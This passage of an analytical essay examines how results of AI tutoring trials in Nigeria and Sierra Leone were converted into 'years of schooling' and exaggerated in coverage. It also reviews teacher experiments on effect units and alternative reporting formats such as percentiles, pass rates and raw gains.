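Some of these qualifications were lost again in press coverage. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reported that "Nigerian students can make years' worth of academic progress in just weeks", although the students in the trial were volunteers from nine schools in one city. It gave the gain as "1.5 to 2 years of regular schooling", omitting the qualifiers "roughly" and "similar settings".

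A later World Bank blog post, *People-centered AI in education*, left out a different detail, the English effect. According to the summary on the UN Economic Commission for Africa's website, students gained 0.31 SD, "equivalent to roughly 1.5–2 years of typical schooling". The 1.5 years comes from the English effect, so without that effect the range looks like a margin of error.

The claim doesn't always get less accurate as it spreads. *Six weeks, remarkable progress* (2026), an enthusiastic article on the Lebanese news site Ya Libnan, appeared 21 months after the first blog post. The article still includes the qualifiers "roughly" and "in similar settings", and it presents the figure as an estimate by World Bank researchers.

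### From 1.2 to 1.7 years in Sierra Leone

The technical report was more cautious than the claims that followed. Google's researchers published the confidence interval, left the conversion out of their abstract and wrote that they would "defer any extensive interpretation" until they had more evidence.

The company then repeated the conversion in several blog posts. *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* appeared on Google's main blog. Boa-Guehe (2026), who heads Google's government affairs work with pan-African institutions, repeated the conversion in *Empowering African students and teachers with AI*. Ghahramani's post followed on 9 June, with a shorter version on Google's Africa blog. The same day, the website Blockchain.News published an article by Lang (2026), *DeepMind AI Trial Boosts Math Scores in Sierra Leone by 1.7 Years*.

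| Version | Wording | Effect in SD? | Confidence interval? | Low- and middle-income benchmark mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's technical report | "roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning progress" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google's main blog | "roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning progress" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Boa-Guehe | "1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning progress" | Yes | No | Yes |
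| Ghahramani | "roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning progress" | Yes | No | No |
| Short version of Ghahramani's post | "1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning progress" | No | No | No |
| Lang's headline | "by 1.7 Years" | No | No | No |

The most serious loss is the confidence interval, which disappeared at the first step. Without it, readers will probably mistake the range of 1.2 to 1.7 years for the margin of error. Ghahramani added that students achieved this progress "within the eight-week trial", which makes it easier to misread the figure as a rate of learning.

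Lang's article gives the full range in its text, but its headline gives only the upper end. A summary on a news aggregator, *Google DeepMind AI boosts Sierra Leone students' math skills*, combines two separate results into a gain of "1.2 to 2.5 years". The lower figure is for all students in the Gemini classes, and the higher one is the top of Google's estimate for those who completed 12 hours. According to the aggregator, Google's Gemini wrote the summary.

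### How teachers judge the same effect in different words

Experiments with teachers show that the unit used to report an effect changes how good a programme seems. In *How should educational effects be communicated to teachers?*, Lortie-Forgues, Sio and Inglis (2021) described the same effect to teachers in England in five ways. The effect was 0.15 SD on the national mathematics test that children take at the end of primary school, a test teachers there know well.

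In the first study, 250 teachers rated how informative each description was, from 1 to 7. In the second, another 250 rated how effective each programme was on a similar scale, where 4 meant moderately effective. These teachers believed they were reading about five different programmes of the same length and cost.

| Description of the effect | Average rating for informativeness | Average rating for effectiveness |
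|---|---|---|
| 2 additional months' progress | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Pass rate of 83.2% instead of 79% | 5.19 | 4.43 |
| 56% of treated pupils score above the control group's average | 3.32 | 4.19 |
| An average pupil moves from the 50th to the 56th percentile | 3.33 | 4.10 |
| Average score of 106.1 instead of 105.0, out of 120 | 4.74 | 3.24 |

When the effect was given in months, 71 percent of teachers rated the programme above the midpoint of the scale, compared with only 20 percent when it was given in test points. The pattern was much the same when the researchers counted only the first description each teacher saw. The choice of unit also influenced teachers who said they were extremely familiar with the test.

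Lortie-Forgues and colleagues think the ratings based on test points are probably the most accurate, because teachers know what a point on this test is worth. If so, teachers who hear "two months" will expect a bigger rise in scores than they get. But the experiment can't show which rating is right. An effect of 0.15 SD is above the median for randomized trials in education, so teachers may have underrated the programme when they saw a rise of 1.1 points.

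The experiment also used a modest conversion. An effect of 0.15 SD equals two months on the Education Endowment Foundation's scale, but it would be almost a full year at the Nigerian paper's rate. Teachers might have rated the programme even higher if they had read "an extra year of schooling", but the researchers did not test that wording.

In a follow-up, *Should We Communicate the Uncertainty of Educational Effects to Teachers?*, Lortie-Forgues, Sio and Inglis examined what happens when teachers also see a margin of error. They randomly assigned 495 teachers to three groups. One group read only the average effect. The second also read that the effect could be between 1 and 3 months, and the third that it could be between 0 and 4 months, with equivalent ranges when the effect was in percentiles or test points.

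The wide range lowered the average rating for effectiveness from 4.27 to 3.99, while the narrow range made no significant difference. Neither range made the description harder to understand. The unit mattered more than the range, since programmes again scored one point higher when their effects were given in months (4.57) than in test points (3.57).

In a second study with 500 other teachers, the wide range also reduced trust in the people who had written and published the result, from 4.28 to 4.01. Researchers who report their uncertainty therefore lose a little trust, which gives anyone promoting a programme a reason to leave the uncertainty out. Google may have left out its interval for another reason, since short blog posts often omit such details. But the interval was about 0.46 SD wide, about 1.5 times as wide as the widest range in these experiments.

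A smaller experiment found a weaker influence. For *How useful are interpretation aids for communicating large-scale assessment results to teachers?* (2025), researchers at the Technical University of Dortmund showed 75 teachers differences in reading between groups of pupils, such as boys and girls. The teachers found months of learning more useful than SDs, but the unit only slightly changed how large the differences seemed. The researchers had hoped to recruit 200 teachers, and judging a gap between boys and girls is different from judging a programme that a school could adopt.

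### Five months in the British government's plan

The British government supports its case for AI tutoring with a figure from research on human tutors. In a press release of 26 January 2026, *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, it said that one-to-one tutoring can speed up a pupil's learning "by around five months". It also said it wanted to bring AI tools "to a similar level of quality" and make them available to schools by the end of 2027.

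*DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) traces the five-month figure to Education Endowment Foundation research on tuition by teachers, teaching assistants and other adults. Becky Francis, the foundation's chief executive, said that the evidence on AI tutoring "is in its infancy".

By 16 April, when the government published *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, "around five months" had become "up to 5 months", which turns an average into a maximum. The government offered £300,000 each to up to eight organisations, and by late June it had chosen six companies, according to Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026).

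The government does not claim that the new tools will add five months, and it plans to test them in schools before offering them nationally. But a reader could easily take the figure as a forecast. Some educators make a similar argument. Leswell, research lead at the English school group Swale Academies Trust, cites the five months and Bloom's two sigma as evidence for tutoring, then presents AI as a possible way to offer it more widely.

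The British and Google figures can't be compared directly because they convert effects into time differently. A minister who compared them would rank human tutoring and Gemini the wrong way round. The published figures are five months for a human tutor and 1.2 to 1.7 years for Gemini, which makes Gemini look three or four times as effective. But 0.15 SD is two months on the Education Endowment Foundation's scale, so five months is probably a little under 0.4 SD, which is more than Gemini's 0.26 SD. Gemini's effect would be between three and four months on the foundation's scale, and the effect of human tutoring would be about 1.8 to 2.5 years at Google's benchmarks.

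### Donors, companies and school purchases

Other claims appear next to spending decisions or policy advice, but it is seldom clear whether they influenced them. The World Bank post that gives the figure of 1.5 to 2 years of schooling also advises governments to consider innovative approaches and calls for "serious investment" in computers, electricity and internet access. Boa-Guehe's post introduces Google's work as "starting with proven results in math & literacy" but gives results only for mathematics. It also announces an agreement with Ghana's education ministry and a partnership with the African Union Commission to train at least 150,000 university students and staff by 2027.

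Google has since expanded its education work. Rojas (2026), in *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*, reports that in November the company began adding the feature tested in Sierra Leone to every Google Classroom. Kinoti (2026), in *Empowering Educators and Learners in Sub-Saharan Africa*, announced a programme with Fab AI and the Gates Foundation, which had both worked on or supported the trial, for teachers in Kenya, Ghana and South Africa. Neither the trial nor its conversion into years necessarily caused this expansion. In a statement that Ghahramani quotes, Sierra Leone's education minister, Conrad Sackey, welcomed "strong evidence" without mentioning years of schooling.

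According to The Decoder, Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, was excited by the Nigerian findings but acknowledged that this was "just a single pilot program". Microsoft makes the chatbot that the students used.

A purchase in Brazil followed a much less dramatic result. *Brazil Tested EduTech AI in Schools Before Buying. Will Gates?* (Vota, 2026) describes how the state of Espírito Santo let economists randomly choose which of 178 schools would use Letrus, a tool that gives students AI feedback on their essays. Over the 2019 school year, Letrus raised essay scores on the national secondary-school exam by 0.094 SD. Adding paid human graders didn't raise scores further. The state then bought Letrus for all final-year students in its public high schools.

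The economists compared the effect of 0.094 SD with a median of about 0.05 SD for programmes aimed at students of that age, so it was a good result. Vota contrasts this with the Gates Foundation, which in September 2026 pledged about $400 million for AI in schools before it had comparable evidence for the tools it was promoting. The foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, described its education work as still fairly small.

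School districts in the United States are also making decisions about AI with little evidence. *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), by the American education organisation Accelerate, reports that Miami-Dade has given Gemini to more than 105,000 high-school students, while New York City and Los Angeles have moved to restrict generative AI in classrooms. Accelerate cites a Stanford review that found strong causal evidence in only 20 of more than 800 papers on AI in schools.

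### Attention and disappointment

Someone can believe that the Nigerian programme worked and still reject the two-years-of-schooling figure. The education writer Nick Potkalitsky, in *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?*, calls the Nigerian and Harvard results "significant findings" that should make sceptics pause, but he describes the years figure as an extrapolation. In his view, the trial found only that supervised practice with AI, on top of normal lessons, improved English scores in one setting. He warns that school districts are usually buying access to a platform, without the teachers and lesson plans that were part of the programme.

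The researchers applied the figure of 1.5 to 2 years to the six weeks. Potkalitsky misunderstands them as saying that students might gain that much if the effect grew over a full school year, which is much more believable than the original claim.

A school that expects two years of progress in six weeks will see an ordinary success as a failure. Letrus had an effect of 0.094 SD over a whole school year, which converts to between five and eight months of schooling at Google's benchmarks. Khanmigo's second-year effect was similar, at 0.084 SD. A district might cancel either programme for falling short of the headline claims, even if nothing else at the same price would have done better.

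Lortie-Forgues and colleagues warn that such disappointment could also make teachers doubt their own ability to run a programme, and eventually the value of research. Their experiments did not follow teachers for long enough to see whether this happens. In *Learning during COVID-19*, the American test provider NWEA warns that describing learning in months or years may lead teachers to rush through the curriculum to "catch up", which it considers especially damaging in mathematics.

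On the other hand, a result may be of little use if people can't understand it. In the first English experiment, 76 percent of teachers rated the description in months above the midpoint for informativeness, compared with 27 percent for percentiles. Schools may pass over a useful programme if its results look trivial. The Nigerian trial would probably have attracted much less attention if its result had been reported as "English scores rose by 0.24 SD", and attention can bring money for better research. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* describes trials planned for 2027, including a test of Gemini's Guided Learning for mathematics homework in up to 51 English schools.

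The harm an exaggerated figure does depends partly on the programme. The Nigerian one cost about $48 per student, so schools that adopted it because of the headline might still get good value even if the true gain were a third of the published one. If a programme is expensive and has a small effect, the same exaggeration could lead a school to waste a large part of its budget.

Exaggeration also hurts developers who describe their results cautiously, because a busy head teacher would probably be more impressed by a claim of a year's progress than by a claim of two months'. Few schools can check such claims themselves. Lucas (2026), in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'fragmented and insufficient'*, reports that a pilot funded by the British government found most education technology companies' claims about their products "impossible to substantiate".

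## The case for reporting in time, and the alternatives

Many researchers who report effects in months or years know the weaknesses of these units. Kuhfeld, Diliberti and colleagues (2023), in *Typical learning for whom?*, write that they have publicly criticized "months of learning" but still use it occasionally, when they think the benefit of being understood outweighs its weaknesses.

### Why researchers report in time

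Everyone can picture a year of school, but most readers can't interpret the usual alternative, the standard deviation (SD). The World Bank post that introduced equivalent years of schooling gives the example of an Indian programme that would raise mathematics scores by 0.6 SD after 90 days of attendance. Most people would first ask what a standard deviation is, and even economists find it hard to picture the difference between a child with that gain and a child without it.

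Ordinary schooling is also a sensible comparison because governments already pay for it and parents have been through it. An effect that is small relative to the spread of test scores can be large relative to what students learn in a weak school system. The median effect in randomized trials in poorer countries is 0.10 SD, which equals six to eight months of schooling at Evans and Yuan's benchmarks. A finance minister who saw only the 0.10 SD might think it negligible and cancel a programme that taught students more than half as much reading as another year at school.

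The post's analogy with disability-adjusted life years also relies on a concrete image. Readers who learn that malaria causes the loss of 111,000 such years annually in Latin America may imagine more than 100,000 people dying a year early. According to the post, this image is not quite right, since the total includes years of illness and may fall on far fewer people, but the figure is still useful. This is a good argument for using an imperfect unit, but a weaker one for the way researchers now report years of schooling, because health researchers largely share one set of weights for illnesses, while education researchers each choose their own benchmark.

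A time unit also doesn't help much when a school or ministry has to choose between several options, which is the decision it usually faces. Sherman Dorn, in *“Weeks/days of learning” is well-intended bad interpretative factoid*, criticizes an evaluation of performance pay for American teachers that found an effect of 0.03 SD in reading and called it three weeks of learning. Readers could not tell whether three weeks was good without knowing what other policies achieve. The figure also looked more exact than it was, because one week equalled only about 0.01 SD and reasonable changes to the analysis moved the result anywhere between zero and four weeks.

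A gain of a third of a year does not mean that a ministry could save a third of the annual school budget, an inference that Baird and Pane warn against.

### Months of progress in England

Since 2011, English schools have been reading about effects expressed in months. That year the Sutton Trust, an education charity, published a 20-page guide to help them spend new funding for disadvantaged pupils. The Education Endowment Foundation then took over the guide and turned it into a website, the Teaching and Learning Toolkit. Elliot Major and Higgins, in *Celebrating the 5th birthday of the Teaching and Learning Toolkit*, recall that they modelled it on a consumer guide and chose months because teachers would understand them immediately.

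The share of school leaders who consulted the Toolkit when spending this funding rose from 11 percent in 2012 to 69 percent in 2021, according to *The Teaching and Learning Toolkit* (Higgins, Katsipataki and colleagues, 2022). Schools also had to publish how they spent the money, so reporting effects in months cannot explain the whole rise. Nobody knows how many schools used the Toolkit to justify decisions they had already made.

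The Education Endowment Foundation's *Teaching and Learning / Early Years Toolkit Guide* (2023) converts effects with a fixed table. These are some of its rows:

| Effect size (SD) | Months of progress |
|---|---|
| −0.04 to 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.05 to 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.10 to 0.18 | 2 |
| 0.19 to 0.26 | 3 |
| 0.27 to 0.35 | 4 |
| 0.36 to 0.44 | 5 |
| 0.45 to 0.52 | 6 |
| 0.96 to 1.00 | 12 |

The scale treats one SD as about a year of progress for every age and subject. The guide does not explain why. On American tests, children gain about one SD in reading between first and second grade, but 15-year-olds gain only about 0.2 SD a year. An effect of 0.15 SD, which the table converts to two months, would therefore equal about two months of progress for a seven-year-old and more than nine months for a 15-year-old. Higgins and colleagues, who wrote the Toolkit, call the conversion "problematic", particularly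 because progress varies with age, but say they adopted it because they needed a measure that was easy to understand.

The table also tends to round up. At 12 months per SD, an effect of 0.10 SD would be 1.2 months and an effect of 0.36 SD would be 4.3 months, but the table gives two and five. Rounding can also make small differences near a boundary look important. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Why successful implementation starts before delivery begins* reports that pupils in a mathematics programme made one extra month of progress on average, and those eligible for free school meals made two. The second figure is twice the first, but the effects behind such figures could be as close as 0.09 and 0.10 SD.

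The foundation has raised the minimum effect that counts as one month of progress. The minimum was 0.02 SD in the Sutton Trust-Education Endowment Foundation's *Teaching & Learning Toolkit* (2016) and is 0.05 SD in the current table. A programme with an effect of 0.03 SD would therefore have been credited with one month of progress in 2016 but is now credited with none. The rate of about 12 months per SD stayed the same.

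Most of the other changes have been to the evidence. In 2021 the researchers stopped averaging the results of about 250 existing meta-analyses and began analysing more than 2,500 individual studies. The estimated gain from better feedback to pupils fell from eight months to six, although most other results changed by a month or less. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Teaching and Learning Toolkit — Explainer* describes later changes, which excluded studies published before 1990 and those with fewer than 30 pupils. These changes should make the effect sizes more reliable, but they can't correct a benchmark that is wrong for older pupils.

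The Education Policy Institute (2026), another English organisation, calculates months differently. It ranks all pupils by their results and finds the gap in average rank between two groups, as a fraction of the whole ranking. To convert that gap to months, it multiplies by 43 for children finishing their first year of school, 64 for those finishing primary school and 99 for 16-year-olds. A gap of about 0.36 SD puts two groups roughly a tenth of the ranking apart. By the institute's method, that is about four months for the youngest children and ten months for the oldest, but on the foundation's scale it is five months at any age.

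With a fixed scale, researchers can't pick a benchmark with slower yearly progress to make their own programme look better, and the Toolkit's programmes stay in nearly the same order in months as in SDs. The conversion causes trouble mainly when readers take the months literally or compare them with figures from elsewhere. An AI company that uses the adult-literacy benchmark of 6.5 years per SD reports 78 months for an effect that the foundation's scale converts to 12.

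### Baird and Pane's four options

Baird and Pane compared years of learning with three other ways to report an effect. The first compares the effect with a known quantity, such as the gap between two groups of students or the effect of smaller classes. The second gives the change in an average student's percentile, and the third gives the change in the share of students who pass a threshold, such as proficiency.

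They judged each option on six properties. The table shows where they found a clear strength or weakness.

| Desirable property | Years of learning | Comparison with other effects | Percentile change | Passing a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to interpret | Strength | Weakness | – | – |
| Clear and plausible assumptions | Weakness | – | Strength | Strength |
| Adds little statistical uncertainty | Weakness | – | Strength | Strength |
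| Gives results in a plausible range | Weakness | – | Strength | Strength |
| Similar results however one calculates it | Weakness | Weakness | Strength | – |
| Keeps all the useful information | – | – | – | Weakness |

Percentiles ranked best and years of learning worst. To find the percentile, an analyst assumes that scores follow a bell curve and calculates what share of the control group would score below a median student whose score changed by the size of the effect. This avoids dividing by annual growth, which can produce centuries of learning when growth is close to zero. The percentile methods converted the grade 11 reading result to a loss of eight or nine percentile points, whereas its conversions to years ranged from −276 to +37.

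Researchers with the full set of scores can also count how many control students a student would overtake with the gain, without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. In Baird and Pane's mathematics data, this gave a rise of 6.7 percentile points, compared with 6.3 from the bell curve, so switching methods could exaggerate the programme's effect only slightly.

Reporting the share of students who pass a threshold did almost as well. On this measure, the personalized learning programme raised the share of students proficient in mathematics by 3 percentage points, from 27 percent. But the measure ignores progress that does not take a student across the threshold, and it depends on where the threshold is. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.24 SD raises the pass rate by about 9 percentage points when half of the control group pass, but by only about 4 when 90 percent do.

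Comparing an effect with others answers Dorn's question about realistic alternatives, but how large the effect looks depends on the comparison. The reading effect of 0.13 SD was about a fifth of the gap between Black and white students in the study, and nearly twice the gap between urban and rural students. The second comparison makes the effect look larger only because the urban-rural gap was tiny, and the estimate of that gap was so imprecise that it meant almost nothing.

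Rankings of programmes are imprecise too. Sims, Anders and colleagues, in *Experimental education research*, found that with typical confidence intervals, an education trial with the median effect could not be reliably distinguished from trials with effects between the 10th and 70th percentiles. A claim that an AI tutor "beat 75 percent of programmes" would therefore need a confidence interval as much as a claim in years does.

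### What percentiles hide

Percentiles don't require an annual benchmark, but they still depend on the test and on how much students' scores vary. In the Harvard physics experiment, an effect of 0.73 to 1.3 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to between the 77th and the 90th. That is more believable than a gain of several years of schooling, and it may be accurate for a test on one lesson. A reader could still take it to mean that the student had overtaken most of the class in physics as a whole.

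Percentiles can also exaggerate gains among children who have learned very little. In the Ugandan reading trial, 96 percent of the control group scored zero, so a child who learned to read a single word would have outscored 96 percent of that group. A normal curve can't be used to estimate percentiles here because the scores are far from normally distributed.

The same gain also moves students up by different numbers of percentiles depending on where they start. An effect of 0.24 SD takes a student from the 50th percentile to the 59th, but from the 10th only to about the 15th, and from the 90th to about the 94th. On a bell curve, more students score near the middle, so an average student overtakes more people for the same number of points. Measured in percentiles, a programme that raised everyone's scores equally would appear to help average students most.

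A percentile describes a student's position among others, so it can hide progress that everyone makes. If every Nigerian student took part in the Copilot programme and gained equally, the average student would still be at the 50th percentile nationally. Percentiles make sense in a trial because the control group provides a fixed comparison. NWEA's pandemic research gets a fixed comparison by using an earlier cohort, and it also reports scores in the test's own points.

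Percentiles may also be harder to use than Baird and Pane assumed. Teachers in the English experiments found them much less informative than months or pass rates. Lortie-Forgues and colleagues cite an older recommendation to report the difference in raw scores when readers know the test, and to use a format similar to percentiles only when they don't.

### The Nigerian and Sierra Leonean results side by side

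The table gives the main results of the Nigerian and Sierra Leonean trials in several formats. The percentiles and pass rates assume that scores follow a bell curve, and the pass rates use an invented pass mark that 30 percent of control students reach.

| Format | Nigeria, English | Nigeria, whole test | Sierra Leone, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size | 0.24 SD | 0.31 SD | 0.26 SD |
| New percentile of an average student | 59th | 62nd | 60th |
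| Pass rate, compared with 30% in the control group | 39% | 42% | 40% |
| Compared with the median trial in poorer countries (0.10 SD) | 2.4 times | 3.1 times | 2.6 times |
| Schooling at the adult-literacy benchmark (4.7–6.5 years per SD) | 1.1–1.6 years | 1.5–2.0 years | 1.2–1.7 years |
| Schooling at American growth rates for similar ages | 1.3 years | 1.6 years | about 10 months |
| Education Endowment Foundation's scale | 3 months | 4 months | 3 months |

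The three rows that express the effect as time contradict one another. The same English result in Nigeria is worth three months in one row and up to 19 months in another, depending on the benchmark. The percentile and pass-rate rows don't require that choice, and they make the effect look more modest. A rise from the 50th to the 59th percentile is useful, but few people would call it two years of progress.

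The row comparing the result with other trials is probably the most helpful for a ministry. The Sierra Leone result is in the top quarter of trials in poorer countries, though it looks less exceptional beside trials of a similar size.

All these formats need a margin of error. In Sierra Leone, the confidence interval runs from the 51st to the 69th percentile, from a 31 percent to a 49 percent pass rate, or from zero to six months on the foundation's scale. With any of these ranges, readers would see that the programme's benefit could have been very small or very large.

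### Raw gains and reading benchmarks

All the formats in the table start from an effect size, so they have the same problems that Rossiter and colleagues found in effect sizes. The Center for Global Development's *A Standard Deviation of What?*, which presents their findings to general readers, argues that every study should show what children can now do that they could not do before. In reading, this means reporting extra letters or words per minute alongside the SDs.

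Raw gains need context, because few people know whether five more words per minute is a lot. The post recommends adding benchmarks, such as how many children went from not reading at all to reading a little, or became fluent enough to understand a text. In one Colombian programme, 9 percentage points more children reached the reading benchmark for their grade. Benchmarks have to suit the language, because fluent readers get through fewer words per minute when the words are long. Like all thresholds, they leave out gains by children who don't cross them, so researchers should report them alongside the average gain.

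The same approach would work for AI tutors. Henkel and colleagues' result in Ghana can be stated as about three more correct answers on a 35-question test. A few sample questions would show readers what kind of mathematics was involved. The researchers in Nigeria could have reported how many more students could write a correct paragraph or understand a passage from their textbook, if the test measured those skills.

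Companies can report AI tutoring results without time units, as Google and Eedi, a British mathematics platform, did for a 2025 trial. It involved 165 students at five British secondary schools. Some got help from human tutors by text chat. Others got help from LearnLM, a Google model designed for teaching, and human tutors checked its messages before students saw them. Students helped by LearnLM solved 66.2 percent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 percent for those helped by human tutors alone.

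Readers can understand a difference of 5.5 percentage points without an annual benchmark. By a standard approximation, it is about 0.14 SD, which would convert to between eight and eleven months of schooling at the benchmarks Google used in Sierra Leone. That would be an extraordinary claim for a small advantage over human tutors in a short trial. But the percentages depend on how hard the problems were, so readers can't use them to compare LearnLM with a tutor in another trial.

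### When a figure in time is defensible

A conversion into time is much safer if it meets five conditions:

1. Students take the same test before and after the programme, or tests linked by a vertical scale.
2. The benchmark is the growth of the trial's own control group.
3. That growth covers the same grade, subject and part of the year as the effect.
4. The converted figure has an interval that includes the uncertainty in both the effect and the benchmark.
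5. A later test shows how much of the gain remains.

The first three conditions make the numerator and denominator comparable. Even with the right test and grade, students who start at different levels can grow at different rates. Kuhfeld and colleagues describe two groups of American third graders, each 4 points behind in reading. Students with low scores normally gain 13.3 points in a year and those with high scores 7.7, so the same gap is 30 percent of a year for the low scorers and 52 percent for the high scorers. A randomly assigned control group avoids this problem because its students start at about the same level as the treated ones.

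Suppose that control students gain 12 points on such a test over a nine-month school year, and treated students gain 15. The 3-point difference is a quarter of a school year, or just over two months. If the confidence interval for the difference runs from 1 to 5 points, the converted interval is roughly one to four months, and slightly wider once it includes the uncertainty in the control group's growth. If the difference has shrunk to 2 points by the following term, the lasting gain is a month and a half. A school could reasonably use these figures, though they are much smaller than "two years in six weeks".

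None of the four AI tutoring trials with published conversions meets all five conditions. The Ghana trial comes closest, because Henkel and colleagues used their own control group's growth on the same test, but they combined several grades and gave no interval for their estimate of about a year. The other three conversions use benchmarks from other populations. All four use the effect at the end of the programme, before anyone could know how much of it would last.

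When the ideal benchmark isn't available, Kuhfeld and colleagues advise researchers to try every plausible one and publish the range. They recommend not reporting time at all if the results are as far apart as one month and two years. The Sierra Leonean effect converts to about four months at the growth rate measured among Vietnamese children, ten months at American rates and up to 1.7 years at the adult benchmark, so by that advice Google should have left the conversion out.
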